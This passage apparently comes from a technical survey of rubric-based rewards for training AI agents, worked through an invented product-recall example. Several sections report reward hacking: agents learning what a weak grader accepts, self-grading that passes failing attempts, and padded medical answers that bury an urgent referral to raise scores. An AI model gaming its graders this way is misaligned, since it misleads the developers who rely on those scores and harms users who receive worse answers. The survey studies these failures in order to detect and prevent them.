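| Fixed list of 21 criteria | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| New criteria for each task | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |

The fixed list did about as well as the task-specific criteria, even on unseen apps and in banking, which the training had not covered. This is encouraging for general criteria, although a version that combined task-specific criteria with separate credit for each step did better, at 85.3, 61.5 and 20.4. The list had no equivalent of the four supplier items, so the experiment does not show what happens when specific criteria are applied to the wrong kind of task. The instructions also defined success, whereas someone deciding on a recall has to work out what matters.

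The grader could also mark a criterion as not applicable, which excluded it from the reward. This happened in 10.7% of verdicts on the fixed list and 1.9% on the task-specific criteria. One fixed criterion, about handling time correctly, was inapplicable in two-thirds of the attempts. A sudden rise in this share is a useful sign that an agent has met an unfamiliar type of decision. On the recall, four of the ten supplier items, or 40%, would be inapplicable. From this figure the developer would know where to look, but not that the checklist also lacks an item on testing.

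*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained on expert-written rubrics in a simulated company gained between 4.5 and 7.4 percentage points on three outside tests of tool use. These gains show that useful skills carried over, but they don't show whether the rubrics missed anything.

### Criteria that every answer meets or fails

A developer can also learn something from the verdicts themselves. *RuACT* (2026) measures how often a criterion drops out of GRPO's comparison because all the answers in a group meet it or all of them fail it. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on the medical questions from Gunjal and colleagues, with *G* = 8 answers to each question. For each criterion *j*, the satisfaction rate is the share of answers that meet it:

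$$\hat{p}_j = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} s_{ij}$$

A criterion is "unreachable" for a group of answers if none of them does what the criterion intends, and "saturated" if all of them do. Of 122,768 observations, each covering one criterion and one group of answers, 25.19% were unreachable and 35.69% were saturated, leaving only 39% that could influence training.

These labels describe only the sampled answers, so the model may be able to meet a criterion that all eight answers fail. If it meets a criterion 10% of the time, all eight answers will fail it in 43% of groups.

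Saturated criteria can conceal differences in quality. All the answers about a supplier might name a risk, for example, while only one names the risk that should decide the choice. When another model rated how well each answer met a saturated criterion, its ratings differed within a group of answers in 71% of cases. *RuACT* splits such criteria into narrower ones and keeps those that separate the current answers. On new answers, this raised agreement between the reward's ranking and an independent judge's from 57.7% to 60.8%. With shuffled criteria, the reward distinguished slightly more pairs of answers but agreement fell to 53.6%, so a criterion that separates answers does not necessarily separate good answers from bad.

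Saturation is a particular problem for fixed checklists. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, the agent met about 95% of the applicable fixed criteria after 25 of the 100 training steps. *RARE* (2026) similarly found that more and more of the original criteria stopped distinguishing between answers as training went on. Differences in reward then depend on the few criteria that still distinguish between them, even if those are the least important. A high score at this stage shows that the agent has learned the checklist, but a coverage gap would not lower that score.

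An agent often fails to meet unreachable criteria because it has not been told what the grader checks for, rather than because it is too weak. In a test on 100 unreachable cases, adding the criterion to the prompt raised the share of answers that met it from 1.13% to 91.25%, while general instructions raised it only to 3.38%. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar effect with whole rubrics. Their untrained model scored 0.25 on the medical rubrics without seeing them and 0.75 when it was given them.

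This test needs a second step when the decision is unfamiliar. Suppose that no answer about the recall mentions contract length. If the developer adds that item to the prompt as a hint, the agent will probably discuss contract length and earn the point, but the extra passage does nothing for the recall. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the agent only needs teaching. The developer should also compare answers written with and without the hint, using judges who have not seen the checklist. If the hint does not improve the decision, the criterion is irrelevant and the agent was right to ignore it.

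### Comparing the training grader with a stronger one

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), a separate team from RubricArmor's, track another signal. They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and tested them every 20 steps on questions outside the training set. Both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, graded the test answers.

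In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the training grader's score and the stronger grader's score both rose at first. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger grader's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The training reward reflected neither decline and averaged 98% in medicine and 95% in science late in training.

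The direction of the two curves is more informative than the distance between them. A grader that always scores answers 20 points too high produces a constant gap and cannot make one score fall while the other rises. A grader whose errors change with the style of the answers could, which is why Yang and colleagues also looked at individual criteria. By step 600, the training grader was accepting 41.5% of the medical criteria against the stronger grader's verdict and rejecting only 2.5% that the stronger grader accepted. This imbalance suggests that the model had learned what the training grader would accept.

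Overall agreement between graders can hide a coverage gap. Gandhi and colleagues had the agent grade its own attempts again and compared its verdicts with those of GPT-5.4. Agreement barely changed during training, from 90.8% to 89.0%, but the agent passed a growing share of the attempts that GPT-5.4 failed, up from 22.1% to 34.9%. Developers should therefore track wrongly awarded points separately.

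Yang and colleagues' two graders used the same criteria on the test questions, so a widening gap between their scores mainly indicates grader error. The fall in the stronger grader's score may indicate a coverage gap, because the test criteria differed from the training criteria and the model was getting worse at things its training rubrics may not have covered. The weak training grader could also have caused the fall. Repeating the run with a strong training grader would help separate the two explanations.

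A second rubric can also have the same blind spot as the first. In the medical run with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues' model improved from 0.21 to 0.31 on HealthBench's own criteria, while judges without a rubric rated its HealthBench answers slightly worse than before. The separate criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave a better warning. The score on question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1 during training, but the score on the separate criteria, written by physicians, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These assessed whether the answer got the decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. Extra criteria are most useful as a check when they assess a different kind of quality from the training criteria.

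Yang and colleagues' remedy is to leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, but the model can no longer earn a particular point every time. Dropping half the criteria raised the average score given by the stronger grader late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping 60%, which they tried only in medicine, did slightly worse than dropping none.

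Leaving out criteria at random works less well when several of them express the same requirement. If three criteria do, and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block improved the results further. Neither version can fill a coverage gap, because a consideration missing from the full checklist is also missing from every subset of it.

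Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second grader. They show the model the rubric, sample its answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's requirements without seeing it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, so it can suggest when to stop training. However, it cannot detect coverage gaps, because the method takes whatever the model writes with the rubric in view as the ideal.

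### Telling the causes apart

Having judges compare decisions without the checklist is the only one of these checks that can reveal a consideration nobody wrote down. It doesn't require many comparisons. With 100 pairs of answers from the trained and untrained agents, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a 65–35 preference for the untrained agent would be a clear warning. The pairs should cover several types of decision, with results counted separately for each. An agent that wins most comparisons can still have a rare and serious fault, so the judges' reasons for the pairs it lost are worth reading too.

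The next step is to match each reason to a criterion. *AdaPRA* (2026), which trains data-science agents, automates a similar check. A model took 387 observed behaviours that an earlier filter had discarded and matched all but nine of them (97.7%) to one of 17 criteria. A high match rate is reassuring only if the criteria are precise. Most of the nine unmatched behaviours were minor, but two concerned agents that had trained their final model on only a small part of the data.

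If a reason matches a criterion, the grader may have misjudged the answer on that criterion. Mehta and colleagues test for this by editing an answer so that the correct verdict changes, then checking whether the grader's verdict changes too. For the supplier checklist, a developer could delete the evidence for a 10% chance of late delivery and see whether the agent still gets the point. If no criterion matches, the reason can become a new criterion. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) does this during training, and a later section discusses such revisions.

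| Symptom | Likely cause | Check that tells it apart |
|---|---|---|
| The training grader's score rises while a stronger grader's score on the same criteria falls | Grader error | Edit answers so that the correct verdict changes, and see whether the training grader's verdict changes too |
| Strong graders prefer the trained agent with the checklist, but judges without it prefer the untrained agent | Coverage gap, or poor weighting | Match the judges' reasons to criteria: no match means a gap, while a match that other items outweighed means poor weighting |
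| Answers get longer and score higher, but contain more errors or irrelevant material | Coverage gap: too few absence-based criteria | Add up the weight of the criteria that penalise errors and padding, then remove the padding and see whether judges prefer the shorter answer |
| The grader marks many criteria as not applicable | Unfamiliar decision type, with a high risk of coverage gaps | Ask experts what matters to the decision before they see the checklist, and compare their list with it |
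| Every answer meets a criterion | Saturation | Have a judge rate how well each answer meets it: different ratings mean the criterion is too coarse, while equal ratings suggest the agent has learned it |
| Every answer fails a criterion, even when the prompt states it | Weak agent, or missing information | Supply the necessary facts and try again: continued failure points to a weak agent |
| Every answer fails a criterion, but the agent meets it when the prompt states it | Untaught behaviour, or an irrelevant criterion | Compare the answers with and without the hint, using judges who have not seen the checklist |

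## Putting general requirements above specific criteria

A layered rubric has a short list of general requirements that apply to every decision and, beneath them, specific criteria that apply only under stated conditions. This gives the grader precise criteria for familiar decisions. When a decision is unfamiliar, the grader can ignore criteria meant for other kinds of decision and still apply the general requirements.

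The recall repair in this section is calculated from the invented example. The measured evidence comes from tests in which models pick the better of two answers, from training on chat, writing and medical questions, and from graded financial research reports. None of these studies tested whether a layered rubric written for some types of decision works on other types.

### Building the layers

A developer could build a layered rubric for decisions in four steps:

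1. **Write the general requirements.** The six requirements of decision quality are a reasonable start. Each one should give the grader something definite to look for.
2. **Identify the decision type.** Before anyone grades an answer, a person or model reads the task and decides which known types it matches, if any.
3. **Select the specific criteria.** Each has a written condition, such as "applies when the company is choosing whom to buy from".
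4. **Provide a fallback.** If the task matches no known type, or the match is doubtful, the grader uses only the general requirements and the developer sends the task to an expert.

The table shows part of such a rubric.

| General requirement | When choosing a supplier | When considering a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Compares options that differ in ways that matter | Compares at least three suppliers that could deliver the part | Compares recalling, continuing to sell and pausing sales |
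| Gives the chance of a bad outcome and the evidence for it | Gives each supplier's chance of late delivery | Gives the chance of a defect and of injury before a warning reaches customers |
| States what the company wants to protect and what it would give up | States how much more it would pay for reliable delivery | States what cost it would accept to prevent an injury |
| Values what can be learned before an irreversible step | Says whether a trial order is worth its cost before signing | Says whether a test is worth its cost, including any harm while it runs |

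The conditions also change how the score works. Let *a* be 1 if criterion *j* applies to task *x* and 0 if it does not. The weighted sum then becomes:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j a_j(x)\,w_j c_j}{\sum_j a_j(x)\,w_j}$$

A criterion that doesn't apply is left out of both the points earned and the points available. The developer should set the value of *a* before grading, based only on the task. If the grader set it separately for each answer, an agent could make the supplier criteria apply by writing about suppliers.

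Separate conditions work better than a single label when a decision combines two types. If a faulty part forces a company to recall a product and replace the part's supplier, a system that allows only one label would drop either the recall criteria or the supplier criteria, although both matter.

The developer also has to avoid counting the same thing twice. An answer that gives a supplier's chance of late delivery meets both the specific criterion and the general requirement above it. One solution is to give the weight to the general requirement and use the specific criteria to define how an answer meets it. A decision type with many specific criteria then carries no more weight than one with few.

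### Repairing the recall checklist

Answer A (recall now) scored 8 points on the ten-item supplier checklist, and Answer B (test first) scored 6. Identifying the task as a recall removes the four items about suppliers, but the two answers then tie because the remaining six items still don't cover everything that matters in a recall.

The next step is to add the general requirement "values what can be learned before an irreversible step". Answer B meets it by showing that a $0.5 million test lowers the expected cost from $4 million to $1.3 million. Answer A mentions the test but not what it is worth. B now scores 7 out of 7 and A scores 6 out of 7, so training favours the better decision.

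Adding the requirement while keeping the supplier items is less reliable. If the requirement has weight *w*, B scores 6 + *w* and A still scores 8, so B scores higher only when *w* is greater than 2. If A also discussed spare capacity and contract length, it would score 10, and *w* would have to be greater than 4.

| Version of the checklist | Answer A (recall now) | Answer B (test first) | Training favours |
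|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten items | 8/10 | 6/10 | A |
| Supplier items removed | 6/6 | 6/6 | Neither |
| Supplier items removed, requirement on learning added | 6/7 | 7/7 | B |
| Supplier items kept, requirement added with weight 1 | 8/11 | 7/11 | A |
| Supplier items kept, requirement added with weight 2 | 8/12 | 8/12 | Neither |
| Supplier items kept, requirement added with weight 3 | 8/13 | 9/13 | B |
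| Supplier items kept, requirement added, every item must hold | Fail | Fail | Neither |

The last row applies a strict version of the weakest-link rule. Answer B fails because it doesn't mention suppliers, so an irrelevant item distorts the result even more under this rule than under a weighted sum.

The new requirement also avoids a problem with the criterion "recommends a test before acting", which would reward the wrong answer if testing exposed customers to too much harm. Suppose a defect would cause $20 million of harm during the test. Testing first would then have an expected cost of $5.3 million, so an immediate recall at $4 million would be better. An answer that included this calculation and recommended the recall would still meet the new requirement.

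An answer could still value the test correctly, recommend the recall anyway, and score 7 out of 7, the same as Answer B. The developer can fix this by adding another general requirement: "compares the options' expected costs and recommends the lowest, or justifies a different choice". If Answer B includes that comparison, it scores 8 out of 8, while the inconsistent answer scores 7 and Answer A scores 6.

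### Deriving criteria from general principles

The repair was easy because the right requirement was already known. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to automate such repairs by giving a language model a fixed set of general principles and having it write new criteria for each pair of answers it compares.

The judge first works out what the user wants and sets red lines on safety, instructions and facts. It then lists the one to five differences between the answers that matter most, and uses the principles to turn them into weighted criteria. For each criterion *k*, it gives a verdict *v* from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better). The system averages the verdicts by weight:

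$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If only one answer crosses a red line, that criterion counts 100 points against it, which outweighs everything else. The judge compares each pair in both orders and treats contradictory results as a tie. A program checks the requirements it can, such as a word limit.

In the recall example, the judge would probably notice that only Answer B recommends a test. It might write a criterion about learning before acting, with a weight of 3, and give A a verdict of −2. If it also wrote a criterion about background detail, with a weight of 1, and gave A a verdict of +1, A's score would be (−6 + 1) / 4, or −1.25. A would lose even though nobody had written a criterion about tests in advance.

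Experts wrote the first version of the principles. A second model then proposed additions, deletions and rewordings, and the system kept the versions that best predicted human preferences on about 2,000 pairs of answers. Jia and colleagues used two other collections of answers to measure how much each part of the design contributed. The table shows how often the system agreed with the reference preference.

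| Version | RewardBench v2 (mixed tasks) | PPE (Chinese users' preferences) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| Experts' first version of the principles | 85.4% | 74.6% |
| Criteria derived from the question alone | 86.2% | 75.5% |
| Both answers visible, but no list of differences | 88.9% | 80.6% |
| No principles specific to a domain | not tested | 80.9% |

The wording of the general requirements mattered more than anything else in the table. Scores were five to eight percentage points lower with the experts' first attempt at that wording, so a developer should test general requirements on real pairs of answers before relying on them. Adding principles for particular domains raised the score by only 1.4 points on the Chinese preferences, which cover more than 40 kinds of request. Jia and colleagues saw no benefit from these principles on the more objective tests.

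The system also worked as a training reward. A model trained with it averaged 71.3 on five public tests, against 68.4 with a conventional reward model that gives each answer a single score. When the reward used the same principles but scored answers one at a time, the average was 69.4. These results come from one starting model, and the version trained with the full system scored a point lower than the version trained with the conventional reward on a test of emotional understanding.

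A judge that compares answers may miss a consideration that all of them omit. If neither recall answer considers who could be hurt during the test, the judge has no particular reason to write a criterion about it. The simplified principles that Jia and colleagues published do not help, because they describe a good chat reply, with headings such as accuracy, efficient use of words and empathy, and do not mention irreversible steps. A developer who used this method for decisions would need to replace this top layer of principles.

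### Sorting tasks before grading them

Writing the criteria before any answers exist keeps them from depending on the answers. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, do this with a template shared by all tasks and a module for each kind of task. A small model labels the task, using a general category when its confidence is low. A larger model then uses the template and module to write weighted criteria, which stay the same for every answer to that task.

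The reward combines the rubric score with two other signals. One is the share of exact requirements, such as length limits, that pass a check by code. The other is an overall score from a judge that does not use the rubric. With *s*ᵣ for the rubric, *s*₍c₎ for the code checks and *s*₍g₎ for the overall judgement, all between 0 and 1, the reward is:

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

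When a task has no exact requirements, *s*₍c₎ drops out and the denominator becomes 1 + *α*.

The overall score can make up for missing criteria, because the judge can mark an answer down for a fault the rubric does not mention. On RewardBench v2, the rubric alone scored 77.0, the overall judgement alone 80.0, and the two together 84.7. Adding code checks raised this to 85.1. In a training experiment with one small model, combining the rubric with the overall judgement raised the average over three tests only slightly, from 47.2 with the rubric alone to 47.8. Adding code checks raised it to 49.9.

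However, Weng and colleagues reduce *α* steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps, so this protection fades. Suppose the original supplier checklist gives the recall answers rubric scores of 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, while the overall judge gives A 0.4 and B 0.8. At the start, A's reward is 0.60 and B's is 0.70. They tie at step 400, and by step 600 A leads 0.72 to 0.64. The higher reward goes to the worse answer late in training, when the agent has had the most practice at exploiting the checklist.

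Weng and colleagues chose this schedule because answers become more alike in overall quality as training goes on, so the overall score separates them less well. They did not compare it with a constant weight. For unfamiliar kinds of decision, keeping the overall judgement throughout training seems safer.

The training data included about 3,000 invented tasks in which someone needs help with a decision and important information is missing. These tasks are unusually close to the decisions discussed here. But the main tests measured instruction following, chat and writing, so the gains of 4.7 to 8.7 points across four models do not show that decisions improved.

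*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also sorts tasks by type, but uses the type to choose a scoring rule. Its four types are evidence reasoning, decision support, high-risk constraints and creative work. In decision support, criteria about whether the user can act on the answer count five times as much as other criteria. In high-risk tasks, answers lose points for violations. When the sorting model's confidence is too low, the system falls back to plain yes-or-no scoring.

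The method then reduces the list of criteria. It first removes those on which graders often disagree. If all the graders agree on *n*ₐ of the *n* answers they check against a criterion, its estimated reliability is:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1+n_a}{2+n}$$

With a threshold of 0.80, the method keeps a criterion if the graders agree on 13 of 15 answers, because the score is 14/17, or 0.82. It drops the criterion if they agree on only 12, which gives 0.76. From the remaining criteria, it selects those that best distinguish between the systems under test.

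On decision-support tasks from a financial research benchmark, the reliability filter kept 286 of 624 criteria. A selection of 49 criteria closely reproduced the ranking from the larger set, while random selection needed 131. Using fewer criteria reduces the grading work, but a ranking based on the original criteria cannot reveal what they omit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover a dimension missing from the candidate criteria.

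The reliability filter could even create a coverage gap. A general requirement leaves graders more to interpret, so they may disagree about it most on an unfamiliar decision. The filter would then remove the only item that applied to that decision. A developer should reword such a requirement and retest it before dropping it.

The evidence for sorting by type is mixed. When Chen and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 30% of the tasks, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring systems shrank from 94.9 to 84.0 points. Mislabelling 10% had no effect. But a wide gap does not show that a ranking is correct, and scoring by type matched a human ranking of the financial systems no better than uniform yes-or-no scoring did. Each had a correlation of 0.88.

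Four types are also too few for choosing specific criteria. Supplier choices and recalls would both count as decision support, so sorting by type would not remove the four supplier items from the checklist for recalls.

### Requiring related criteria to hold together

A layered rubric groups related criteria, and the developer has to decide how to score each group. ProRubric, a method published in September 2026 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, gives credit for a group only if an answer meets every criterion in it.

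The medical result described earlier motivates this rule. Training with a weighted sum raised a 4-billion-parameter model's coverage (its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria) but more than halved its appropriateness (its score on the separate physician-written criteria). Most of this drop came early. When the experimenters repeated the runs and saved the model every 50 steps, appropriateness had fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50.

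One user wrote only "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required it not to bury the referral in text. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that a weighted sum encourages such answers because each criterion adds a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet.

Before training, the experimenters tested the weighted-sum reward by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

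ProRubric uses a language model to sort each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. For an urgent medical question, the stages might be ruling out dangerous causes, deciding on tests and telling the patient where to go. The model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit for an error such as delaying urgent care.

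Let *q* be 1 if an answer complies with a criterion and 0 otherwise. Leaving the failure clauses aside, the score *s* of group *k* and the total reward *R* are:

$$s_k = \prod_{i \in k} q_i, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_k W_k s_k}{\sum_k W_k}$$

*W*ₖ is the combined weight of the criteria in the group. The *q* values are multiplied, so a single failure reduces the group's score to zero.

This makes meeting one criterion in isolation less valuable to the agent and completing a whole group more valuable. Suppose there are ten equally weighted criteria, four of which form one group. Under a weighted sum, meeting one more criterion always adds 0.1 to the reward. Under ProRubric, if the agent meets each of the other three criteria in the group half the time, independently, the average gain is 0.4 × 0.5³, or 0.05. If it meets each of them 95% of the time, the average gain is about 0.34.

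The table compares ProRubric with other changes to the reward. Most figures are averages of three training runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, most critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
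| Same criteria, one overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the weighted sum without reducing coverage. The gain was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the weighted sum. The smaller model trained with ProRubric answered the fever message with a reply that was about half as long and met both physician criteria.

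The model's answers were still much less appropriate than before training, partly because ProRubric adds up the group scores, so an agent can still make up for failing one stage by adding material for another. Judges that compared whole answers without a rubric disagreed about whether training with ProRubric had helped. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna in 80%.

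A penalty for moving too far from the original model reduced the loss. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. A developer willing to give up some coverage could therefore keep most of the original appropriateness.

### Missing criteria or the wrong aggregation

Mahmoud and colleagues blamed a similar medical decline on criteria that left out important kinds of failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes its decline to the weighted sum instead. Its best evidence is that grouping the criteria, without changing their wording, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Each of the three runs with grouped criteria beat all three weighted-sum runs, which suggests that how the scores were combined caused part of the decline.

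The same experiments also support the explanation based on missing criteria. The experimenters kept the weighted sum and added one criterion, which required an answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised the score from 36.8 to 43.1.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* leaves this criterion out of ProRubric because it nearly duplicates the physicians' criteria. That overlap is a good reason not to count it when comparing methods. But the training rubrics had not covered what the physicians were checking, and adding the criterion helped, as one would expect from filling that gap.

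ProRubric's failure clauses also add content to the criteria. None of the original criteria penalised a needless high-risk test, and adding such a test to an answer raised the weighted-sum reward by 0.3 points. Under ProRubric, the same edit lowered the reward by 5.8 points, compared with 1.4 when the experimenters grouped the original criteria without rewording them. The full method therefore changes both what the grader checks and how the verdicts are combined. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

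In medicine, giving one overall score for the whole list worked as well as ProRubric, but this result fits either explanation. A judge who gives a single score can mark down a rambling answer even if no criterion mentions rambling.

The evidence that aggregation is the main cause is weaker for science questions, where appropriateness fell by 11.2 points under the weighted sum. Changing only the aggregation recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5.

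The recall example shows how the two problems interact. Suppose a developer keeps the supplier items and puts the checklist into four groups:

- **Framing:** the scope, the options and what the company wants to protect
- **Judgement:** the chance of a bad outcome and the reason for the recommendation, plus the requirement on learning if the checklist has it
- **Action:** the person responsible
- **Suppliers:** the four supplier items

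The extended version of Answer A discusses all four supplier topics and still recommends an immediate recall.

| Scoring | Answer A | Answer B | Extended Answer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 8/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| Groups | 6/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| Weighted sum, with the requirement on learning | 8/11 | 7/11 | 10/11 |
| Groups, with the requirement on learning | 4/11 | 7/11 | 8/11 |
| Groups, with the requirement, supplier items removed | 4/7 | 7/7 | 4/7 |

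Grouping alone produces a tie between A and B, while the requirement alone leaves A ahead. Using both puts B ahead of the original Answer A, but an agent could still outscore B by covering every supplier topic. Only the last version gives B the highest score of the three. A developer should therefore remove irrelevant criteria and fill known gaps before deciding how to combine the rest.

### When a general requirement is enough

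The recall repair worked partly because Answer B had already described the test and its value, so the grader only had to recognise that this met the requirement. If no answer mentions a test, the grader has to work out for itself that one is possible, and it may accept a vague sentence about gathering more information. The grader can use a general requirement to find a gap only if it can work out what would satisfy the requirement in the new case.

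This depends partly on the grader's ability. The system built by Jia and colleagues agreed with the reference preference on 75.1% of RewardBench v2 when its judge had 8 billion parameters, and on 90.7% when it had 235 billion. On JudgeBench, a set of mostly reasoning and knowledge questions, the scores were much closer, at 89.5% and 91.6%. A small grader may therefore do well on familiar questions but fail to apply a requirement that needs careful reading.

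The grader also needs the facts. Suppose a law gives the company 24 hours to report a suspected defect. A grader who does not know this law could decide that an answer meets every general requirement even though it recommends a two-day test and never mentions reporting. Including the relevant rules in the task would help both the grader and the agent.

A developer can check this before training. The grader reads an unfamiliar case without seeing any answers and lists what an answer must do to meet each general requirement. Experts do the same separately, and the developer compares the two lists. If the experts' list says an answer must consider injuries during the test and the grader's does not, the requirement needs clearer wording or the grader needs more information. Until the lists broadly match, the developer should leave that type of decision out of training and have experts grade it.

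This check still misses anything that falls outside the general requirements. The six requirements of decision quality cover what the decision maker wants, so if a company cares only about its costs and its customers, an answer can meet all six without accounting for a danger to bystanders. Specific criteria derived from those requirements would probably leave out the danger too. Developers should therefore compare the general requirements with the inventory of past decisions, and add a requirement whenever a consideration that settled a decision fits under none of them.

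## Writing and revising criteria as new decisions arrive

A layered rubric's author has to write it before the decisions it will grade arrive, while an adaptive rubric changes as they come in. A language model can read the description of a new task and write criteria for it before any answers exist, or it can study the answers an agent gives during training and revise the criteria to address what it finds. The first method could supply criteria for a recall when the rubric's authors had considered only suppliers. The second can catch faults in the agent's answers that nobody would have predicted.

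The measured evidence comes from agents that use websites, fix software or search for information, and from graded answers to chat, science, medical and script-writing prompts. None of the experiments tested agents on business decisions such as a product recall.

### Writing a rubric from the task description

*ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) tests the first method. A language model reads a task description and proposes five qualities to grade, each with a weight and a description of five score levels. The grader then scores every step of an agent's attempt on every quality. The system writes one rubric for each type of task and reuses it for all attempts.

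The main test used WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on websites. Three people rated a sample of attempts, and Ding measured the correlation between each rubric's scores and these ratings, where 1 is perfect. Ding also used the scores to pair better attempts with worse ones for training an agent.

| Rubric | Correlation with human ratings | Tasks completed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Generic fixed rubric | 0.51 | 19.1% |
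| Fixed template for web tasks | 0.65 | 22.4% |
| Generated rubric, all steps counted equally | 0.72 | 24.0% |
| Generated rubric, no minimum score for each quality | 0.75 | 25.2% |
| Full system | 0.79 | 27.8% |

Half of the improvement from 0.51 to 0.79 came from replacing the generic rubric with a fixed template for web tasks. Ding attributes only 0.07 to having a model write the rubric. The rest came from giving more weight to the steps that matter for each quality and from rejecting attempts that fall below a minimum on any one quality, which resembles the weakest-link rule. The generic rubric covered helpfulness, fluency and safety, so it was a weak baseline for web tasks. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for matching a rubric to the type of task than for having a model write it.

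Five experts also rated the rubrics for 60 tasks, from 1 to 5, on how completely they covered what success required. The generic rubric averaged 1.6, the template 3.7, the generated rubrics 4.1 and rubrics written by experts 4.5. The generated rubrics sometimes missed specialised points that the experts' rubrics included, such as how the agent should handle a CAPTCHA or a website's limit on requests. Ding examined 50 cases in which the scores and the human ratings disagreed, and 28% of them involved conventions that the task description did not state. A recall has such conventions too, including legal deadlines for reporting a defect.

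The system also wrote a rubric for repairing software, a task for which nobody had prepared a template. Its criteria included understanding the reported issue and keeping the repair small. Across 300 attempts, scores from the rubric correlated at 0.77 with whether the repair passed its tests, compared with 0.59 when GPT-4 scored attempts without a rubric. This is encouraging, but a repair that passes its tests may not satisfy a human reviewer. Software repair is also a familiar subject for language models, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that are new to the rubric writer. Ding is the sole author, and the main evaluator was GPT-4o. Much stronger models have since been released, and they may leave fewer gaps.

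A rubric writer can do better with facts from outside the task description. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to search for sources and write long research reports. One experiment compared three kinds of fixed rubric, each used for 500 training steps. The average score over four tests was 54.7 before this training. It rose to 54.8 with one general rubric, 55.6 with criteria a model wrote for each question from memory, and 56.7 with criteria the model wrote after searching the web. With the search-based criteria, the whole gain came from questions about scientific literature, the kind used in training, where the score rose from 73.4 to 82.8. The other three scores fell slightly on average. Criteria written from memory did just as well on the literature questions but lowered the other three scores more. For a recall, a search might turn up the reporting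 law that the task description leaves out.

### When the rubric writer shares the agent's blind spot

A rubric writer can only penalise an omission that it notices. Suppose an agent overlooks the danger to customers while a test is running in 30% of recalls, and the rubric writer also overlooks it in 30%. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook it in 9% of recalls, and the rubric penalises the agent in the 21% where only the agent overlooks it. If they are the same model and fail on the same cases, both overlook it in 30% of recalls, and the agent can score highly because it never loses points for the omission.

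Shao and colleagues replaced the GPT-4.1 models that wrote and applied their criteria with Qwen3-8B, the model from which they had built the agent. After 1,000 training steps, the agent's average score had risen from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. A model can therefore write useful criteria for a later version of itself. However, the experiment did not count the considerations that both versions missed, and the model writing the criteria had an advantage over the agent because it could compare several answers to the same question.

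A developer can use an inventory of past decisions to measure the blind spots that an agent and its rubric writer share. For each decision, the agent writes a recommendation, and the rubric writer produces criteria without seeing it. The developer then counts how often each misses the consideration that settled the decision, and how often both do. If each misses it in 30 of 100 cases, both would miss it in about nine if their mistakes were unrelated, so 25 joint misses would clearly suggest shared blind spots. Using another company's model to write the rubric may reduce the overlap, as may giving the rubric writer accident reports or legal guidance that the agent does not have.

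This check matters even more when the rubric writer is also being trained. *RARE* cites two such methods, EvoRubric and EvoRubrics. A rubric writer that learns alongside the agent might get better at finding the agent's faults, but it might also come to share them.

### Drawing new criteria from pairs of answers

The second method starts from the agent's answers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* presents a version called OnlineRubrics, which adds criteria before each training update:

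1. The model in training and a control model each answer the same question several times. The control is either the untrained model or the version from the previous step.
2. Another model reads one answer from each, along with the existing rubric. It lists important differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into weighted criteria.
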